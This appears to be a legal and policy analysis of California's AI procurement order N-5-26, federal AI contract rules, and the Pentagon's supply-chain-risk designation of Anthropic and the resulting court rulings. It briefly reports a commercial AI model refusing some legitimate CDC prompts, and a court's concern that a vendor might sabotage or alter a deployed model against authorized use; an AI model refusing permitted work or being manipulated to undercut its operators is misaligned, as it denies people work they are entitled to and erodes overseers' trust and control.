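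GSA narrowed the clause to language models in June 2026 after industry objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Contractors would now get written notice and a chance to fix a violation before GSA could terminate for cause. But the duties on unbiased AI were the only part of the clause to become stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June text was a proposal open for comment, so a vendor should check whether GSA has since adopted it and what changed.

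On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Can one product and one policy satisfy both?

| California's concern | Federal rule | One product? | One policy? |
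|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring harmful bias | Truthful, neutral answers | Yes, because a test does not change any answers | Yes, if it describes the tests factually |
| Correcting harmful bias | No hidden ideological adjustments | Usually, if the correction makes the output more accurate | Yes, with careful wording |
| Governance | Usage policy, model documentation, user feedback | Yes | Yes, and the same documents can serve both buyers |
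| Unlawful discrimination | Neutrality, and federal civil rights law | Yes | Mostly, but California may need figures on disparate impact that a federal agency does not want |
| Free speech and voting | Nonpartisan answers | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance and detention | "Any lawful use" in Pentagon contracts | Often, with different settings | No, if the policy forbids lawful uses that the Pentagon wants |

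**Harmful bias.** Most corrections that California would want also make a model more accurate. Fixing a summary that plays down a woman's medical needs, for example, serves truth-seeking as much as fairness. Bias in images is harder to correct under both sets of rules. If a model draws nearly every judge as a man, the vendor might secretly add "diverse" to each request. California might see that as reducing the problem, but Trump's July order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers. The vendor could instead let users see and change the added instruction, or train the model on more representative pictures of judges.

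A vendor correcting bias in a résumé screener can defensibly remove a score for recent graduation if that score does not predict job performance. Under either government's rules, the vendor cannot add points to every applicant from one racial group, because the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

The wording of a vendor's bias policy could cause more trouble than the product. Cleary Gottlieb noted that Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws criticizes Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the theory that it might force models to produce false results. A vendor that tells California it "adjusts outputs to promote equity" gives a federal reviewer a reason to look closer. The vendor could instead write, "We test whether summaries omit medical needs more often for women than for men," which describes a safeguard that both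 California and federal buyers could accept.

The governance documents overlap too. A vendor can give California and federal buyers the same model card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model. GSA's June draft assigns separate duties to developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. A reseller that collects evidence from its suppliers for a federal contract could reuse much of it in California. But Jenner & Block warns that the federal prime contractor remains responsible for AI suppliers that may not know they are supporting a government contract.

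**Civil rights and civil liberties.** Vendors can use the same neutrality tests for California and the federal government. For example, the paired letters that test a model's respect for free speech can also reveal a political slant.

Restrictions on surveillance are different because they limit what the customer may do. A vendor can set different terms for different customers. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work, for example, permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which its commercial policy restricted. But if a vendor has agreed to let the Pentagon use its product for any lawful purpose, telling California "we prohibit mass surveillance" is risky. The vendor should state which customers and products the prohibition covers.

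Ordinary safeguards can also interfere with government work when there is no political dispute. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to adapt the model. An agency that studies dangerous diseases may need different filter settings from those suited to the public.

### Why the Pentagon designated Anthropic

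US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except the two on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to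 national defense.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Different courts hear challenges under each statute, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
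|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation in late March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | The Pentagon reasonably feared changes to the model |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the statute. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. They then conceded that the company had no access to the deployed model and argued that it might supply a sabotaged update. Lin also pointed out that the day after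 the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

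The two judges in the majority decided that a company can be a supply chain risk without a hostile motive. The statute refers to acts that "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and they read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at people who act by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that ordinary licence terms could now expose contractors to exclusion. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. A vendor that openly limits military uses, and could enforce the limit through an update, may also be treated as a supply chain risk.

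Signing a California certification would not necessarily make a company a federal supply chain risk, because the dispute was about restrictions on the Pentagon's own use. A company could accept the Pentagon's terms for that use and keep stricter terms for state departments without withholding anything the Pentagon had bought. But if it applies the same restrictions to every customer on principle, as Anthropic did with its last two, it may have to give up Pentagon work.

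### Where the designation stands

As of late November, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems and contracts under the 2018 act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided on the request as of 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to it. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. The pattern is real, but it rests on a small sample.

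Lin's ruling limits the damage by rejecting the designation under the other statute, Hegseth's wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the agency orders carrying out Trump's directive. But it leaves agencies free to choose other AI suppliers and to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

A company that sells a case management system built on Claude can offer it to a California department even if another division of the company works for the Pentagon. The company has to keep Claude out of the Pentagon contracts that the designation covers, and would need a second version built on another model for those. The two versions would need separate bias tests.

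### California's own review of federal designations

Newsom signed N-5-26 less than four weeks after the designation. Under section 2, if CDT's chief information security officer reviews a new designation and finds it improper, DGS and CDT jointly issue guidance so that departments can "continue to easily procure" from the designated company.

The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes that might improperly restrict procurement, and recommend a response. GSA's AI clause could conceivably qualify for this review if it made a company change or withdraw products that California buys.

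The order does not define "improper". The term could mean that the company poses no real security threat, that the federal government broke the law, or both. Lin's ruling would support a finding that the Anthropic designation was improper, while the D.C. Circuit's would make that finding harder to defend. Neither court's view of what California should buy binds the state officer, but a finding based on technical evidence would be easier to defend than one that relied only on the more favorable ruling. The order also gives the company no right to submit evidence and does not require the state to publish the result.

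Section 2 may not apply to Anthropic. The California Governor's Office limited the mandatory review to "any new designations", and Hegseth made Anthropic's designation before Newsom signed the order. The dispute clearly prompted the section, but the section reads as an instruction for future cases.

No finding or guidance on Anthropic has surfaced. California still made its discounted Claude agreement in June, while the designation under the 2018 act was in force. CDT's director, Chris Given, told Politico that the designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026). If Given's account is complete, the state did not use section 2 to clear the purchase.

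California probably did not need the executive order to keep buying from the designated company, because the federal designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors buy and does not order states to stop. Guidance from DGS and CDT would mainly reassure cautious purchasing officers.

Federal funding is the most likely complication. Morgan Lewis suggested that section 2 could face a constitutional challenge if California and the federal government reached different conclusions about a supplier on a federally funded contract. Some supply chain rules already apply to federal grants, such as a general ban on spending grant money on certain telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A similar condition for an AI company would bind a state department that accepted the grant, even if California's security officer disagreed. A vendor bidding on a federally funded health or benefits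 system should therefore ask which grant conditions apply to the software.

### The federal push against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which sets a policy of "minimally burdensome" AI regulation. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify state laws the administration considers onerous. He also tied some federal funding to states' AI policies.

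Cleary Gottlieb saw little conflict over illegal sexual content but expected tension over bias and discrimination. The firm added that the administration could attack even the order's less controversial parts, such as watermarking, as onerous.

Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own procurement and use of AI. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 makes a similar exception for states' own use of AI, including through procurement. The framework does not address bias, discrimination or civil rights, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026).

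If Congress passed the framework as written, a California certification limited to the AI that the state buys would probably survive. But the exception for state purchases only restricts what the White House proposes to Congress, so the commerce secretary could still criticize the certification and the task force could sue over it.

To win, the task force would have to show that the certification conflicts with a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution. The December order alone would not be enough, because a president cannot cancel a state's rules by declaring a policy against them. Congress has not enacted a general law overriding state AI rules. There is no certification to challenge yet, and a court would normally wait until one affected an actual bidder.

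### When a state acts as a buyer

California's best defence would be the market participant doctrine, under which courts generally do not treat a state's choices as regulation when it buys or sells like a private business. This matters because the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate interstate commerce, and federal law overrides state regulation that conflicts with it. A city that buys only electric buses, for example, can argue that it is choosing its own vehicles, as a family does, rather than regulating the industry.

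The argument fails when a state uses its spending to control conduct outside the deal. The leading Supreme Court cases fall on both sides:

| Case | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Reeves v. Stake* (1980) | South Dakota's cement plant served residents first in a shortage | Allowed, because a seller can choose its customers |
| *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983) | Boston required at least half the workers on city-funded projects to live in the city | Allowed, because the city was spending its own money on the projects |
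| *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993) | A state agency required contractors on the Boston Harbor cleanup to accept a union agreement | Allowed, because a private owner could do the same for a single project |
| *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) | Alaska required buyers of its timber to process the logs in the state | Lost the defence, because the condition controlled what happened after the sale |
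| *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) | Wisconsin refused to buy from repeat violators of federal labor law | Struck down, because the state was adding its own punishment |
| *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) | Massachusetts restricted purchases from companies doing business in Burma | Struck down, because the law interfered with federal sanctions |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) | California barred many recipients of state money from spending it to influence union organizing | Struck down, because the state was pursuing a general labor policy |

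The 9th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applies a two-part test, as in *Johnson v. Rancho Santiago Community College District* (2010). A government action passes if it meets either part. The first is whether the action reflects the government's interest in obtaining what it needs efficiently, judged by how private buyers behave. The second is whether the action is narrow enough to show that the government was solving a purchasing problem rather than promoting a general policy.

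The test lets California consider more than price. In a 2007 case about clean vehicles for public fleets, the same court held that "efficient" procurement can serve purposes other than saving money. A private hospital would want to know whether a transcription tool makes more errors with some accents, so a state health department can ask this too and still be acting as an ordinary buyer.

How DGS and CDT write the certification will matter a great deal:

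- **Questions about the product on offer** have the strongest defence. They help a department decide whether the product will work safely and lawfully.
- **Questions about the whole company** are weaker. A department buying a text-only assistant may have good reason to worry that the seller's separate image generator produces abuse images, but the state has to explain how the answer bears on its purchase.
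- **Requirements for other customers** are the weakest. If California made a vendor ban predictive policing everywhere as the price of a state contract, the certification would look like regulation of the company's other sales.

A company-wide answer would reveal more about a vendor's conduct, including the kind of problem that the Grok incident exposed, but a product-specific answer is safer in court. DGS could ask about a vendor's record on other products as evidence of its reliability, without requiring the vendor to change those products.

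Newsom's recital that procurement can "shape market behavior" would help a challenger because it sounds like a general policy, but it would not settle the case. Under the 9th Circuit's test, California could admit that it hoped to influence the market and still show that the questions help it buy safe products.

If California lost the market participant defence, a challenger would still need to identify a constitutional or statutory violation. California would have a reasonable defence under the Commerce Clause if the certification treated in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's animal welfare rules for pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

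Section 3 is more vulnerable to legal challenge than the certification, because excluding companies over past court rulings resembles Wisconsin's refusal to deal with labor law violators in *Gould*. The two cases differ in that federal labor law leaves states unusually little room to add penalties, while many privacy and civil rights laws allow state remedies. GovOps could reduce the risk by letting an excluded company show that it has fixed the problem and by limiting exclusion to violations relevant to the contract.

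Section 2 would be hard to challenge under *Crosby*. In that case, Massachusetts used its purchasing to punish companies in a way that disrupted federal policy toward Burma. California would only keep buying from a company that the Pentagon had excluded from its own supply chain. A challenge would be stronger if Congress prohibited states from buying from designated companies, or if a federal grant condition covered the purchase.

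### Free speech objections to required statements

The market participant doctrine does not protect a state that violates the First Amendment. A vendor could object that a certification forces it to speak, or to endorse California's views on bias, to win a contract.

The state can clearly require some statements. A bidder has to describe its product, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. The number of applicants in a bias test is such information. A company that does not want to provide it can decline to bid.

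A vendor's freedom to decline a contract does not make every condition in it constitutional. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), groups fighting HIV overseas challenged a requirement to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it made the groups profess a belief as their own and did not just limit how they spent the grant. Vendors could raise the same objection to a California certification that required them to "affirm a commitment to equitable AI."

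The closest warning for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The 9th Circuit found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how their policies defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, among other things. The court's reason was that the law made companies express views on controversial subjects. N-5-26 would similarly have vendors explain their policies, including those on free speech.

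A certification has an advantage over that law because it would apply only to companies seeking state business, not to every large platform. DGS and CDT could strengthen the certification by asking vendors what their products do. For example, a department buying software to flag abusive comments on its public forum needs to know which comments the software flags and how often it makes mistakes, but not the vendor's opinion of what counts as hate speech across the internet.

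Leaving "harmful bias" and "human autonomy" undefined is risky because a vendor has to take a position on them before it can answer. Tying bias to existing anti-discrimination law would make the vendor's statement more factual. For autonomy, California could use the form to ask whether people can tell that they are using AI and can reach a human employee.

Federal buyers face a similar objection. They can require a model that answers questions accurately, but a company could challenge a requirement to disown diversity programs in products or activities unrelated to the contract. Lin's ruling made a comparable distinction, allowing the Pentagon to choose another vendor but not to punish Anthropic for criticizing its policies. The D.C. Circuit panel saw no constitutional violation in its part of the dispute.

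California could also face a retaliation claim if it ended a vendor's contract because the vendor publicly opposed the certification. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects existing government contractors from losing their contracts for speaking out, though courts must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a contracting party. The case involved a trash hauler who had criticized a Kansas county's officials. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

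## How vendors and their advisers responded

Companies have said very little publicly about N-5-26. OpenAI told reporters it was "glad to see Governor Newsom continuing to lead on AI", while Google and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026). The quoted sentence doesn't mention the certifications or any of the three areas, so it does not show whether OpenAI would sign one.

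The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, responded on the day of the signing. In *Statement from SVLG's ICAP Executive Director Ziyang David Fan* (2026), Fan, who heads the group's AI policy institute, wrote that the order "reflects the pace and complexity" of decisions about AI, but he neither supported nor opposed the certifications. In June the group published an assessment of AI in local government, based on interviews and survey findings. Its announcement, *SVLG Releases First-of-its-Kind Assessment of Local Government AI Adoption in California*, quotes Fan calling for "shared standards" and procurement guidance. The group also wants the state to support a sandbox where local agencies can test AI on synthetic data, according to Route Fifty's *Business group calls for better coordination as California adopts AI* (2026). At least one business group therefore favours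 the idea of common rules, but it was discussing local agencies, which N-5-26 does not cover, and standards are easier to support before they are written.

There is no known statement on the order from TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, Chamber of Progress or the large cloud and business software suppliers. None is known from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or TechEquity either, although civil liberties are one of the order's three areas. These organizations may have posted statements on their own websites or issued them after the July deadline. Trade groups have also had little to respond to. They can oppose a bill at its hearings, but the order provides for no public comment, and there is no draft certification.

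When Newsom signed the order, CalMatters reported that unions and technology donors were both watching his record on AI. In February, union leaders had pledged not to support him for president unless workers got more protection from AI. The order contains no such protection. The California Governor's Office press release on the order also announced a statewide online consultation about AI's effect on jobs.

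The most detailed criticism came from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. In *California's AI Contradiction* (2026), it accuses Newsom of abandoning the reasoning behind his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. He had objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions regardless of risk. R Street thinks N-5-26 does the same, because a tool that summarizes meeting notes would face the same standards as one for predictive policing. It also objects that the order has undefined terms, no threshold for compliance and no appeals process, and that Newsom bypassed the Legislature.

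R Street is right about "harmful bias" and "human autonomy". It also lists "manipulation of information" among the things vendors must address, but that phrase appears only in the recitals. The complaint about a single standard is premature, since the words "as applicable" would let DGS and CDT write a much shorter form for the meeting-notes tool. The point about appeals will matter more if the state makes the certification a condition of award, because a rejected bidder would then need a way to contest the decision.

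Companies' responses are even harder to trace. No vendor is known to have published an attestation for N-5-26, changed a product because of it, or given up state work to avoid it. Anthropic, which had declined to comment, signed its discounted contract with the state three months later. NationGraph's count of solicitations measures what governments wanted to buy, so it doesn't show how vendors responded. Companies have still taken an interest in California policy. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been heavily involved in state bills and ballot initiatives, often in partnership with online safety groups.

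One supplier, Darwin, did use the order in its marketing. Its *California Just Put a 120-Day Clock on AI Governance* (2026) says the order "hardwires governance requirements directly into California's contracting process". The same text ran as sponsored content in Industry Insider, where it called bias governance "a procurement gate". A vendor could easily mistake the sponsored version for the publication's own reporting.

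### What law firms told their clients

Law firms wrote much more, because their clients wanted to know whether to do anything before 28 July. Their alerts are also advertisements, so the firms had some reason to make the order sound urgent.

The most common advice was to compare existing policies with the order's three areas. DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026) recommends this, as does Alston & Bird (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) adds watermarking to the review. Baker Botts (2026) suggests thorough internal audits of products, particularly for surveillance, discrimination and speech. The firm also tells companies to settle the requirements with their own suppliers. This is especially useful for a company that builds on someone else's model, since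 getting answers from the developer may take months.

Cleary Gottlieb advised clients to start with a "privileged inventory" of their AI tools and practices, in which lawyers direct the work so that the company can keep its communications with them about it confidential. This makes sense for a frank first look at possible problems. But a company cannot rely on a bias test in an attestation and also refuse to show the test to the buyer. It should decide early which records it is willing to disclose, and it should not sign a statement that its confidential findings contradict.

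The firms also differed on timing. Cleary Gottlieb told companies to prepare before the recommendations arrived in July. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), published in mid-May, put more weight on watching whether the Governor adopted them. Companies had nothing to sign in July, but early preparation was not wasted, because the state's existing contract terms already cover discrimination and AI errors. Baker Botts also expected the data minimization toolkit to lead to stricter contract terms on collecting and keeping data. Vendors can start preparing for such terms now, since a toolkit is online.

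Several firms warned of conflict with federal policy. Akin Gump wrote that vendors might have to deal with federal and state rules at the same time, and pointed out that both consist mostly of executive orders and proposals rather than legislation. Either could therefore change quickly, which is a good reason to keep federal and state commitments in separate documents.

Pillsbury suggested that a losing bidder could protest if a department awarded a contract to a company that the section 3 reforms had made ineligible. Alston & Bird noted that some litigation is normal for businesses in California, so a broad exclusion rule could exclude many of them. Vendors therefore have reason to review their own court records before competitors do.

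Advisers agreed less about whether companies could influence the outcome. Ropes & Gray called the 120 days a critical window for engagement, and Baker Botts suggested joining the state's AI Community of Practice, though the order does not provide for vendors to be members. But Cat Casey, a partner at Masters AI Legal, wrote in Bloomberg Government that companies could not lobby against a certification before it took effect. Companies can probably still lobby, since no certification has appeared and DGS consulted vendors on its last set of AI terms.

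### How binding the firms thought the order was

Nearly all the firms agreed that the order itself puts no duty on companies, but they disagreed about how certain the next steps were. Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) gives one of the firmest readings, stating that agencies "must develop" certifications that require companies to attest. The table compares the main readings with the California Governor's Office text.

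| Reading | Source | Does the order's text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have no new duties yet | DLA Piper, Pillsbury, Ropes & Gray | Yes. Section 1 calls only for recommendations |
| The order lacks the force of law | Akin Gump | For companies, yes. The Governor's departments still have to follow it |
| Agencies must develop certifications that require attestation | Wiley | No. The certifications "may be incorporated", and would be "allowing" companies to attest |
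| Agencies will take actions that bind companies operating generative AI in the state | Baker Botts | No. Adoption is optional, and a certification would apply only to companies seeking state business |
| Contractors will probably have to watermark AI content | Cleary Gottlieb | Not under section 5, which provides guidance for departments |
| Standards control access to the market from 28 July | Casey, in Bloomberg Government | No. That was the deadline for recommendations |
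| The certifications may reach beyond AI vendors | Wiley | Yes. Section 1 refers to "entities" and "their technologies" |

Some of these firms are more cautious elsewhere in the same alert. Baker Botts, for example, also writes that companies "may be required" to attest. The Governor's press release also supports the cautious readings. It describes an order to "explore" stronger standards and a plan to vet companies "based in part" on their attestations, which suggests that an attestation might count toward a bidder's evaluation without deciding it.

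### Would California's terms become a national baseline?

Ropes & Gray predicted that vendors would adopt California's standards everywhere, as companies that build compliance systems for the state usually do. Pillsbury thought California's AI policies could become the global standard. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that companies that want access to the world's fourth-largest economy will have to demonstrate "baseline responsible AI practices".

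A certification would affect only what the state buys, so the size of California's economy is the wrong measure of its effect. A bank in Los Angeles or a private hospital in Fresno could still buy from a company that had never signed one. The order's figure of 33 leading AI companies in California is no better a measure, because it counts the companies based there without showing how much they depend on state contracts.

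Ropes & Gray cites privacy legislation as a precedent. California's privacy law applies to businesses above certain thresholds that handle Californians' data, even if they sell nothing to the state, whereas a company can avoid a purchasing requirement by not bidding.

The second argument is that keeping two policies costs more than keeping one. This is convincing for safeguards built into the model. If a developer retrains an image generator to refuse illegal requests, maintaining a second model that accepts them would be expensive and strange. But many safeguards are just settings, so a vendor can switch on search logs for a California department and leave them off for everyone else at little cost. It can also adapt a written policy in an afternoon.

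Contractors already face different rules from different governments. Morgan Lewis cites employment terms as an example. Since early 2025, the federal government has prohibited affirmative action and diversity practices that some states still require in their contracts. Companies that can manage that conflict could also manage one set of AI commitments for California and another for the federal government.

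An attestation may also change a vendor's paperwork without changing its product. Penalties for false claims give a company a reason to describe weak safeguards honestly, but not to strengthen them. Departments would have to compare vendors' answers or set a minimum standard to encourage stronger safeguards. Daniel Kim reports that California's existing disclosure rules apply even to contracts where AI plays no meaningful role, a warning that attestations could also become mere paperwork.

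Small vendors could decide that certification isn't worth the cost. Suppose it takes 120 hours of staff time at $100 an hour and a $15,000 bias test, for a total of $27,000. A small company has a one-in-four chance of winning a three-year contract worth $100,000 a year, on which it would make a 20% profit, or $60,000. Its expected profit before the cost of certification is $15,000, so it would do better not to bid. For a company competing for a $5 million contract, the same $27,000 would be only about 0.5% of the contract's value.

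These figures are invented, but the imbalance is real because a test costs no less for a smaller contract. The small company could spread the cost if other customers accepted the same documents. The state could also help by requiring the full evidence only from the winning bidder, before signing. Pillsbury expects certification to be a barrier to entry for some contractors and a credential for those that qualify.

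Earlier purchasing rules have had mixed results:

- **Secure software.** California's standard technology terms accept a federal attestation about secure development. The requirement spread because a second government adopted the first one's document.
- **Construction materials.** California's Buy Clean law of 2017 made suppliers of steel and some other materials disclose their carbon emissions on state projects. Colorado passed a similar law in 2021.
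- **Document formats.** In 2005, Massachusetts told its agencies to adopt OpenDocument, a file format that Microsoft Office did not then support. Two years later the state added Microsoft's own format to its approved list.
- **Cloud contracts.** When California had trouble getting cloud software vendors to sign its terms in 2025, DGS let agencies buy with a purchase order instead.

Other governments copied the rule in the first two cases, while the state adjusted to its vendors in the last two. Four examples are too few to predict what will happen with AI, but they are a reason to watch other states' solicitations for California's wording. Casey expects the states to diverge, with as many as 50 different procurement standards. Alston & Bird describes another way the language could spread, with businesses borrowing it from the certification for their own contracts with AI suppliers. This could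 happen even if no other state followed California, but only once the certification exists.

### A file to prepare now

A hypothetical company has 200 employees and a product that drafts letters to benefit claimants. The product is built on another developer's model, accepts uploaded files and does not generate images. Akin Gump expects certifications to require coordination between product, engineering and compliance teams, but each document should still have one owner who can answer a reviewer's questions.

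| Area | Document | Owner | Date | Replace when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | A sheet listing what users can upload, generate and share, with the procedure for checking uploads and reporting to NCMEC, and the developer's signed statement about its model | Product manager | 1 December 2026, for version 4.1 | The product gains an image or sharing feature, or the developer changes the model |
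| Harmful bias | A test report comparing letters for claimants who differ only in name or language, with the number of cases, the results and any fixes; also a page naming who can stop a release | Lead engineer | 9 November 2026, for version 4.1 | The model, instructions or supported languages change, or a year has passed |
| Civil rights and civil liberties | A use policy covering speech, voting, autonomy, detention and surveillance, which separates what the company controls from what the department controls and lists exceptions for other customers | General counsel | In force from 16 November 2026 | The company signs a contract with different terms, or the developer revises its usage policy |

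The company should begin with a list of every AI feature in the product, which it needs anyway for the state's existing disclosure rules. If it has never tested for bias, it should state that in the file and give a date for the first test. It can keep an old test in the file as long as the test is labeled with the version it covered.

Companies should wait to sign the documents until a solicitation calls for them. A broad statement that a company volunteers in its bid may become a promise in its contract.
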